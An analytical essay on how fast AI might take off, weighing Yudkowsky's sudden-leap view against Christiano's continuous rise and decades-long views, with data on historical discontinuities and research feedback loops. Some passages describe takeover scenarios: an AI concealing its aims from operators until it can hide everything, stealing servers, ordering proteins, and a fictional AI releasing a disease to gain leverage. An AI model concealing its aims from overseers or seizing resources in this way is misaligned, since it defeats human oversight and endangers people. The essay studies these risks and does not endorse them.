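Christiano also argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have almost as much impact. If someone could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone else should have been able to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that only transformed the world, and make enormous profits. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano is confusing technology with its effects. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

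An AI's incentives could also change abruptly. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would expect to be caught, so it might do nothing suspicious. A version that could hide everything might act immediately, even if it came only two hours later. This is Yudkowsky's best example of a threshold, because it requires no jump in ability. It also means that an absence of visible trouble would be poor evidence of safety.

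The historical examples are less convincing, since it is easy to collect inventions that suddenly worked and leave out those that improved for decades. For example, *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips people. A critic replied in the comments that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and true of Go only if "doing it at all" means beating a top professional. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic and suggested that people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years. That is still quick, but it supports a takeoff of years better than one of weeks.

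### Humans and other apes

Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains how they reached the moon. Brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain could also build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in generality.

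Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to argue against the idea that an AI's efforts to improve itself would stall. If each gain in intelligence took exponentially more work than the last, evolution should have needed perhaps ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not, although he admits that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified.

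The best objection is that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence. Christiano argued that evolution steadily improves the traits it selects for, while other traits can change very fast as a side effect. Chimpanzees are almost useless at engineering because evolution did not select them for usefulness. AI companies do select for usefulness, so their systems should become useful gradually. If general intelligence is valuable, designers will also accept extra cost or lower speed to get it early, and the first AI to have it will be weaker than a human.

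Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim at generality, and found it very plausible that the first general AI would be less sophisticated than a human brain. But he argued that if evolution got from an ape to a human by adding only a few genes at a time, a small change that greatly widens ability must exist, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Engineers could find it too, and he saw no reason why a project that had just found it and increased its computing power a hundredfold should need another five years to produce something dangerous.

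This reply shows that a leap is possible, but not that it is likely. Christiano can accept that the step exists and still expect companies to find weaker, more expensive versions of it first. An engineer looking for generality would notice a half-working version, whereas evolution kept one only if it helped an animal survive.

The ape argument applies whether people write an AI by hand or train it, but recent experience with training weakens it. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes many small adjustments that each reduce a network's errors. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought this produced shallow skills across many fields, and he conceded that it might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution had. He also said that nobody had yet seen anything more general than these systems but less general than humans. Such intermediate systems have now existed for more than a year. *If Anyone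 Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that automated hours-long programming tasks in 2025, and others that broke out onto the internet and hacked companies in 2026.

Networks have also grown far more than brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings, while a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The models became much more capable, but no single tripling put one model as far ahead of the rest as humans are ahead of other apes.

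Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows which change mattered in humans. If it was language or science, it may not be a threshold for AI, which learned about both from the start. AI might instead be missing long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and gaining it might suddenly make its other skills much more useful. This could be right, but it is very hard to test, because whenever AI gains an ability without a leap, the missing piece could still be some other ability.

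### Hardware already in place

A hardware overhang exists when the world already has far more computing power than a new AI needs. An AI that became much better at using chips could expand onto existing ones at once, whereas people cannot enlarge their brains by buying more brain tissue. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI rewrites its software and buys or steals access to servers with many times its original computing power. By the time these quick gains run out, it can design new proteins and order them from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and then much faster processors.

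The size of the leap depends on how much hardware is spare. A company that runs its new AI on 1% of its chips can expand it a hundredfold in an afternoon, but a company that already uses half of its chips can only double it. A large overhang of spare hardware was easier to imagine in 2008, when AI projects were small and the world's computers were busy with other things. Today, AI companies build enormous data centres for their own systems and try to keep them busy. Computers that an AI stole elsewhere may also lack the fast connections that a very large model needs.

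The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book still depends on a sudden expansion. A company discovers a technique that makes its AI, Sable, much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and tries it on all its chips for 16 hours. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the technique a *deus ex machina*. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but thinks it turns a story about many competing AIs that improve over years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a technique likely, this is their main disagreement with more moderate forecasters, and they should have spent more time justifying it.

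One reply is that trained networks create their own overhang, because the chips that train a model can then run many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per adjustable number for each token (a short piece of text), and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could in principle generate 90 trillion tokens, enough for a million copies that each produce ten tokens a second. The actual number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. But a company that trained the first AI able to replace its researchers might be able to run a very large number of copies the same day.

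### Copies and faster thought

A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, and the expertise dies with the expert. Once one AI has a skill, its owner can copy that AI onto every available chip. Yudkowsky imagined a working AI that its developers made 100 times larger by adding chips, and that had some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, about 190 years of human thinking would take a week. He argued that the AI would then have much more brainpower than the people who designed it, so it should be able to design something substantially smarter.

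Hanson's side can answer that the designers relied on chips, tools and ideas from an economy of billions of people, and that one AI would at first contribute very little by comparison. More copies might not help much either. In Yudkowsky's own description of the fizzle, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, which would make them a poor substitute for a varied community.

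How far this weakens the argument depends on where AI progress comes from. If most of it comes from a few hundred people in each leading company, an AI only has to outdo them, and a million copies might manage that easily. If it depends on the whole chip industry and thousands of outside researchers, the comparison with the design team is misleading. Thinking faster also does little to speed up slow experiments. A mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as ours would experience a one-day experiment as a wait of 27 years, though it could use that time to plan the next experiment carefully.

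The arguments from copying and speed carry over best to trained networks. Developers already run many copies of the same network, and they do not need to understand how it works to do so. These arguments make it plausible that AI research would speed up a great deal once AI could do all of it, but they do not show by themselves that the whole transition to superintelligence would take weeks.

### What the extinction argument needs

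On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI is "decently likely" to improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But their current argument that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on such a leap. It requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They think thresholds matter mainly because waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything would leave too little time to act.

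Even in the book's scenario, the leap is slower and more complicated than a weekend of self-improvement. Sable becomes dangerous during its 16-hour test, when what it wants to do and can hide changes suddenly, but most of its gain in power comes later. It puts off full superintelligence because it does not know how to make a smarter successor share its goals. It first spends a long time gathering money, chips and influence, and releases a disease that makes people depend on it for cures.

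The critic in the comments on *The Problem* objected that the essay's argument assumed a very fast takeoff, but granted that its recommendations might still hold in a slower one. The critic thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if AIs about as good as people existed for three years before vastly superhuman ones, because researchers could study the earlier AIs and use them to work on safety. Jakub Kraus made the related point in Lawfare in December 2025 that the risk of extinction depends partly on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, and that the book does not settle this.

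A defender of the essay answered with an analogy. If you raise a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down your city, what you learned from the baby dragon has to work the first time the adult could win, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. If two dozen things change as it grows, careful owners might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. The critic agreed that the situations differ but disputed that the lessons would probably fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

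The dragon story is a fair reply to anyone who thinks gradual progress is safe in itself, because a slow takeoff does not remove the problem of the first critical attempt. But the story does not show that the extra years would be useless. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain even without a leap, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that people would learn too little from weaker systems, or would learn enough and carry on regardless. They do believe this, partly because they expect companies and governments to respond badly to warnings. Someone more optimistic about the response can accept every argument about how dangerous superintelligence would be and still think that the speed of takeoff makes a large difference to the risk.

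## The case for a continuous rise over months to a few years

The main alternative to a sudden leap is fast but continuous improvement, in which weaker AI systems change the world before much stronger ones exist. Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress in 2008, though he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks unlikely. Paul Christiano has since taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual progress, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones that apply to AI of any design.

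### Why a weaker version should come first

It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If a capability is valuable, many people are working on it, and one of them will normally get the worse version running first. Christiano expects that version to be almost as useful to an economy or an army, so an incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world full of strong rivals. Gaining more power over events than the rest of the world would be much harder for that AI, because the rest of the world would have AI too.

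The argument relies on competition. In a neglected field, one clever programmer might find an idea that improves results tenfold, but that is much less likely once thousands of well-funded people have tried everything obvious. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano put spending on AI research and development at roughly $10 billion a year and guessed that it would reach trillions before AI transformed the world. But he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started.

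Christiano thinks it will make little difference when AI takes over the last piece of research that people do, because by then people will be adding a little to the AIs' output rather than blocking it. He compares AI with human culture, which overtook biological evolution as a source of new abilities when it became about as fast as evolution, not when it was vastly faster. Similarly, AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as productive as they are. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that one.

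This reasoning predicts smooth progress only in whatever developers are trying to improve. Christiano relied on the same distinction in his reply to the ape argument. AI companies do not try to make their systems good at hiding plans from their operators, so his argument gives little reason to expect that ability to grow gradually. This matters because Yudkowsky's most convincing example of a threshold was an AI that acts only once it can hide everything.

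### How fast "slow" is

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but he meant slow compared with Yudkowsky's. A slow takeoff by his output-doubling test would still be the fastest economic change in history. He objected to the idea that economic growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between. The world economy would double in about two years and eight months at 30%, compared with 13 years at 5.5%, roughly the best rate of recent decades.

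In 2021 he also described how AI research itself might accelerate. At some point, AI makes research as a whole twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, research runs at 4 times its original speed after 6 months, 8 times after 9 months, 16 times after 10½ months, and 64 times before the end of the year. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never adds up to more than 12 months. In practice, something would slow research down before then, such as the time experiments take.

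Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore agree that the last stage would be extremely fast. They disagree mostly about whether AI would already be visibly transforming the world in the year or years before it.

### What the 2021 exchange settled

In September 2021 the two men tried to turn this disagreement into predictions. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field until it matched people, and then to take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would at first earn less than $10 million a year and then roughly double in value each year. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

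Yudkowsky's main forecast was that growth would stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation and institutional inertia would prevent weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, a company might develop the technology for a true self-driving car, but everyone would die a few years before the permits arrived. He also said he shouldn't be very surprised if Codex either stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two.

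Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people like him as surprised by events without saying in advance what those events would be. Yudkowsky offered to bet against any specific forecast for Codex, but such a bet would test the forecast's precision more than whether AI progress would leap. The bigger problem was that both expected impressive and profitable AI products for some years, and their forecasts differ most just before the end, when it would be too late to collect on a bet.

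Past cases did little to settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Christiano could each explain them. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, had broken the earlier trend. Christiano replied that the best Go programs had previously come from individual programmers, so a jump was natural once a large laboratory took an interest. He expected progress in Go to look much smoother when plotted against research spending, although he admitted he did not know the history in detail. He thought no one could produce a similar jump in an industry that had already invested trillions.

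Yudkowsky answered that huge total spending does not mean anyone is funding the right idea. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with total spending on improving transport, and the first nuclear pile was a small part of military research. The main way the argument from competition could fail is that a crowded industry neglects the approach that turns out to be crucial, which is hard to identify in advance.

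Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano 8%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes this as just enough for a gold medal. A betting market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give him twice as much weight, at least if this bet were the only evidence.

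Christiano had explained beforehand that the result would reveal little about continuity. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so it was not a crowded field with a real trend to break. Epoch AI also points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Yudkowsky's forecast of the date was less wrong than Christiano's, but that did not help settle the dispute about takeoff. Christiano, the leading defender of the gradual view, was never close to certain of it. He had also written that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, so by his own rule he should have been at about even odds after July 2025.

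### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A larger collection of cases might show whether jumps are rare. Researchers at AI Impacts spent several years building one, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020). They measured how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record was worth. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining 2 units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the record came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and also robust if they judged that no reasonable continuation of the old trend could explain it.

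A study of 38 trends in 21 areas found large, robust jumps in 12 of the trends (32%). Ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
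| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
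| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps were in measures that mattered less than they might seem to. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Nuclear bombs were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than other explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

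Grace also found that jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This pattern roughly fits Christiano's argument, because people compete hardest over what they want. However, Grace left open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them directly.

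The first transatlantic flight supports both sides. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the ocean until 1919, so 16 years of steady improvement appeared in the transatlantic record at once. Yudkowsky would expect a smooth cause to have an abrupt effect like this. Yet anyone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, and Grace thinks the jump from missiles was similarly predictable. The equivalent for AI would be to track the abilities that contribute to a takeover instead of waiting for some effect on the world.

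On average, each trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, robust jump per year, or one in a hundred per decade. Such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general because, as AI Impacts (2019) explains, the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies that seemed discontinuous. They also worked with unreliable historical data, and the choice of curve can matter a great deal. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date and fits the Royal Navy's ships better.

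Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither jumped by as much as ten years of progress. But a ten-year threshold is far too coarse for a field that changes as fast as AI. A jump worth four years of progress would fall below it, yet could skip a whole takeoff of the kind Christiano expects. The survey makes a leap of the size Yudkowsky expects look unusual, but it doesn't rule out a much smaller one that would be just as hard to respond to.

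### Putting numbers and dates on a continuous rise

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the most detailed early attempt to calculate the length of a continuous takeoff, estimates that AI would take about three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, and less than one more year to reach superintelligence. The model assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AI able to do virtually all cognitive work if they had been given enough computing power and two to five years to experiment with it. The amount required is very uncertain and much larger than any training run of the time used. Developers can close the gap by spending more on chips, using better chips, or finding algorithms that get more from each chip. Davidson multiplies these together into a single quantity, effective compute,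 so a training run with ten times the computing power and ten times the algorithmic efficiency has 100 times the effective compute.

As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of tasks, including those involved in designing chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. Suppose full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute rises tenfold each year, the takeoff lasts four years. If help from AI makes each tenfold rise take a third less time than the one before, the four rises take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the takeoff lasts about two years and five months.

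Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* assumes that AI capabilities increase continuously with training compute and with work on algorithms. His simulations are not evidence against a leap, because they could not have produced an AI that suddenly acquired a missing mental ability. They do show that a gradual process, with no special breakthrough, can take AI from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within four years.

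*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells a faster version of this story month by month. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario that stopped in 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that he had "basically chickened out" at 2027, when AI was beginning to automate AI research, and deleted the last chapter because it was so confusing. The new scenario continues through the part he had deleted:

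- In March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because programming is just one part of research and computing power is scarce.
- By September, a successor is better than any person at AI research as a whole. About 300,000 copies think at 50 times human speed, so they experience roughly a year each week. Algorithms now improve about 50 times as fast, and the main constraint is computing power for experiments.
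- By the end of the year, the company is reaching superintelligence, about nine months after it automated coding.

The scenario's dates have since been revised. Even in 2025, its takeoff of nine months from automated coding to superintelligence was somewhat faster than the median of about thirteen months in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast. A story cannot show that events will happen this way, but it makes the assumptions easier to inspect. The huge workforce in September produces a much smaller gain than its size suggests, and the outcome depends on how much smaller. The scenario also shows how a continuous rise could look like a leap to the public, which sees only the systems OpenBrain releases, while the company's researchers see every intermediate one.

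### Christiano's estimates in 2026

By November 2026, Christiano thought such a rise might be about to happen. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened three nights of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as people do today, and an individual who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military.

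Christiano then gave several probabilities in quick succession, and press reports sometimes mixed them up. Some come from his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, and others from the lectures, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

| Event | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Nobody slows current development | One year | About one in three |
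| AI takeover | None | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them much | One year | Significantly more than 10% |
| Misaligned AI stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | None | One year | Maybe 20% |
| AI takeover | Developers take the fastest and easiest route | Not stated | A coin flip |

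The figures are broadly consistent. The 20% covers more kinds of harm than the 10%, and the coin flip has no deadline and assumes that developers take no care. At full speed, he gives superintelligence a one in three chance and a takeover significantly more than one in ten. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, he must think that well over 30% of the cases with superintelligence would lead to a takeover that same year.

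These are the judgements of one expert, Christiano, and he did not derive them from a published model. They are striking because in early 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at only 25%.

Christiano has changed his timelines but still describes the same mechanism. He told Patel that his main short-term worry was the growing automation of AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into AI research. He described this feedback loop in 2021, when he imagined research speed doubling after six months and again after three more. It is also why he wants companies to stop working on better algorithms "right now", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano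 could have described almost the same world in 2016.

Christiano's economic forecast fares worse. In 2018 he expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and output then doubled within a year, there would have been no time for an earlier four-year doubling, because after three years of growth at about 3%, the economy would have to grow by 83% in the fourth. The takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's own test, and the preceding years would look more like Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end. Christiano could answer that he puts two thirds of his probability on slower paths, and that even on the fast one the weaker systems did come first, but in their short time as the best available AI they were used to speed up AI research instead of the rest of the economy.

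Christiano's new estimate follows from his 2018 argument about how AI improves, but it removes much of the reassurance people took from that argument. A slightly worse version still comes before every better one. If it comes only a few months before, rivals may not have time to build their own, and governments may not have time to learn from it. A continuous takeoff could then give people little more warning than the leap Yudkowsky describes.

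## The case for decades, or for no takeoff

A third group expects AI to take decades to transform the world, or expects no distinct takeoff at all. Its more careful members accept that AI is improving quickly, so it matters exactly what they deny. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that usually come together:

- AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which will dramatically speed up its progress.
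- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.
- Those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive.

People can accept some of these arguments and reject others. The futurist Ramez Naam and the AI researcher Ege Erdil doubt that AI research will speed itself up enough, so they expect AI's abilities to grow more slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly question how soon new abilities will change the world. Robin Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast, but doubts that one project could keep the gains to itself.

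Some of the most useful replies come from Patel, who was fairly sceptical until recently. He once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast, and early in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that he changed his mind within three months. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

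### Many small pieces of knowledge

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly the quality of the mind's underlying method. Hanson thought it was mainly a huge stock of small pieces of knowledge, each useful for a few tasks. A surgeon's training, for instance, is little help with tax law. If Hanson is right, no single discovery would make an AI better at everything, and most of the knowledge it needed would come from other people, who would be improving too.

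Suppose a project discovers 1% of the insights it uses and gets the other 99% from the rest of the economy. If its own researchers become ten times as productive, its supply of insights rises from 100 to 109. That 9% increase might give the project a valuable lead, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. The project could stop sharing its discoveries, but if others stopped sharing theirs in return, it would lose access to far more insights than it withheld.

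Yudkowsky's side replies with a version of the ape argument. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) grants that no mind could do well in every conceivable universe, but points out that human brains work even on the Moon, which is enough like the Earth for past experience to remain useful. This is a good answer to the view that all skill is local, but a weaker answer to Hanson, because about 400,000 people helped astronauts reach the Moon, and most of them had knowledge the others lacked.

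Language models are more of a problem for Hanson's argument, since one training process now produces a system that knows a lot about both surgery and tax law. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, to improve translation, but it turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and at generating images. Similarly, reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many other fields.

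However, one of Patel's own findings seems at first to favour Hanson. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with network designs from the same years. They found that better data explained more than better designs of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Patel replies that the data improved mostly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate artificial text, and that this work takes expertise in machine learning but not in surgery or law.

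Filtering works only if someone has already written the knowledge down. An AI company can use what surgeons have published without repeating centuries of surgery, but learning what they never recorded may require slow work with real patients. Hanson therefore seems right about where most knowledge came from, but less right that one project cannot gather it. The industry has also become more concentrated than his account suggests. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes two or perhaps three companies consolidating their hold on the best models and on the resources to build the next ones, although Lambert expects friction in the self-improvement loop to prevent a fast takeoff.

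### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that people should think of AI as they think of electricity. They expect its effects to be on the scale of the industrial revolution but to arrive slowly. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a notice for a talk by Narayanan, attributes the slow pace to the difference between AI methods, applications and adoption.

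Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example of each stage. A company that creates a new language model has made an invention. Another company turns it into a better legal research tool, which is innovation. The tool then has to spread through law firms, which is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and a later period of adaptation. He also stresses the gap between models and products, because a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

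Electricity followed this pattern. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Faster invention does little to shorten this kind of delay. Suppose a capability takes one year to develop, two years to become a good product and fifteen years to spread. If AI makes development ten times faster, the total falls from 18 years to just over 17.

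This argument is about AI's effects and is compatible with almost any speed of progress inside a laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

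Slow adoption offers the least protection in AI research. A company that builds a model can give it to its own researchers the same day, with no customers to persuade and few rules to satisfy. Narayanan acknowledges that software engineers and AI researchers have faced the question of how to adapt before anyone else. The feedback loop could therefore become strong while most law firms are still testing tools from the year before.

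A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he was seeing nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel replied that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that well-scoped programming is a small part of the economy. But he expects progress in that kind of programming to matter, because it includes much of the work of making AI better at everything else.

Slow adoption is also weak evidence against a sudden takeover. Impressive models and slow-moving firms fit Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end as well as they fit Narayanan's framework. Slow adoption is reassuring only if AI cannot gain power until people adopt it. AI would need machines and factories at some point, but it might not need most businesses to have reorganised around it.

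### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) disputes that AI capabilities will grow explosively. He agrees that AI already helps to build AI, and he expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and he thinks it could die out even if AI did all the research.

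Naam later summarised his evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on programming tests had led people to expect. Per researcher, OpenAI also used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, each doubling of tokens goes with about 7% more experiments, and doubling the experiments would take roughly 1,200 times as many tokens.

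These figures are good evidence that AI activity is a poor measure of progress, but weaker evidence about progress itself. A researcher whose AI suggests better experiments may learn more from the same number of experiments, and a shortage of chips can limit experiments however good the AI is.

Naam also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the current pace. This could explain how AI can do a growing share of the work without any visible acceleration. If AI doubles the amount of research while the next improvement becomes twice as hard to find, progress continues at the same speed, and a company that stopped using AI would slow down.

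The estimate of 5 to 10 draws on a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that paper, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. They estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms, and that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For better AI to keep driving further progress in this way, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort again. They put this threshold at about 15% more research productivity per point.

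They then compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold, which is much closer than Naam's estimate puts it.

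Most of the gap could come from the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with these lower figures gives results much closer to Naam's.

| Assumed gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
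|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7 times |

Even these figures may overstate the loop's strength, because research also depends on chips, so a researcher who works twice as fast does not produce twice as much. But the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 could therefore be well below the latest value. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The loop's present strength supports Naam's claim that an explosion has not begun, but it does not support a confident forecast that one won't begin in the next few years.

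Naam's claim in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration now looks wrong. As Patel points out, METR concluded that November that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But progress can accelerate without sustaining itself, for example if a company also buys more chips each year. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress was getting faster but that the price of each unit of it was rising.

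More copies of an AI might make up for a weak loop, but Naam thinks they mostly add speed. A thousand agents can solve many separate problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, additional agents soon stop helping with harder problems. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a possible counterexample because many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. However, one success doesn't show how much was due to the size of the swarm and how much to the ability of each agent. Naam says he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like.

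### Is mathematics a preview?

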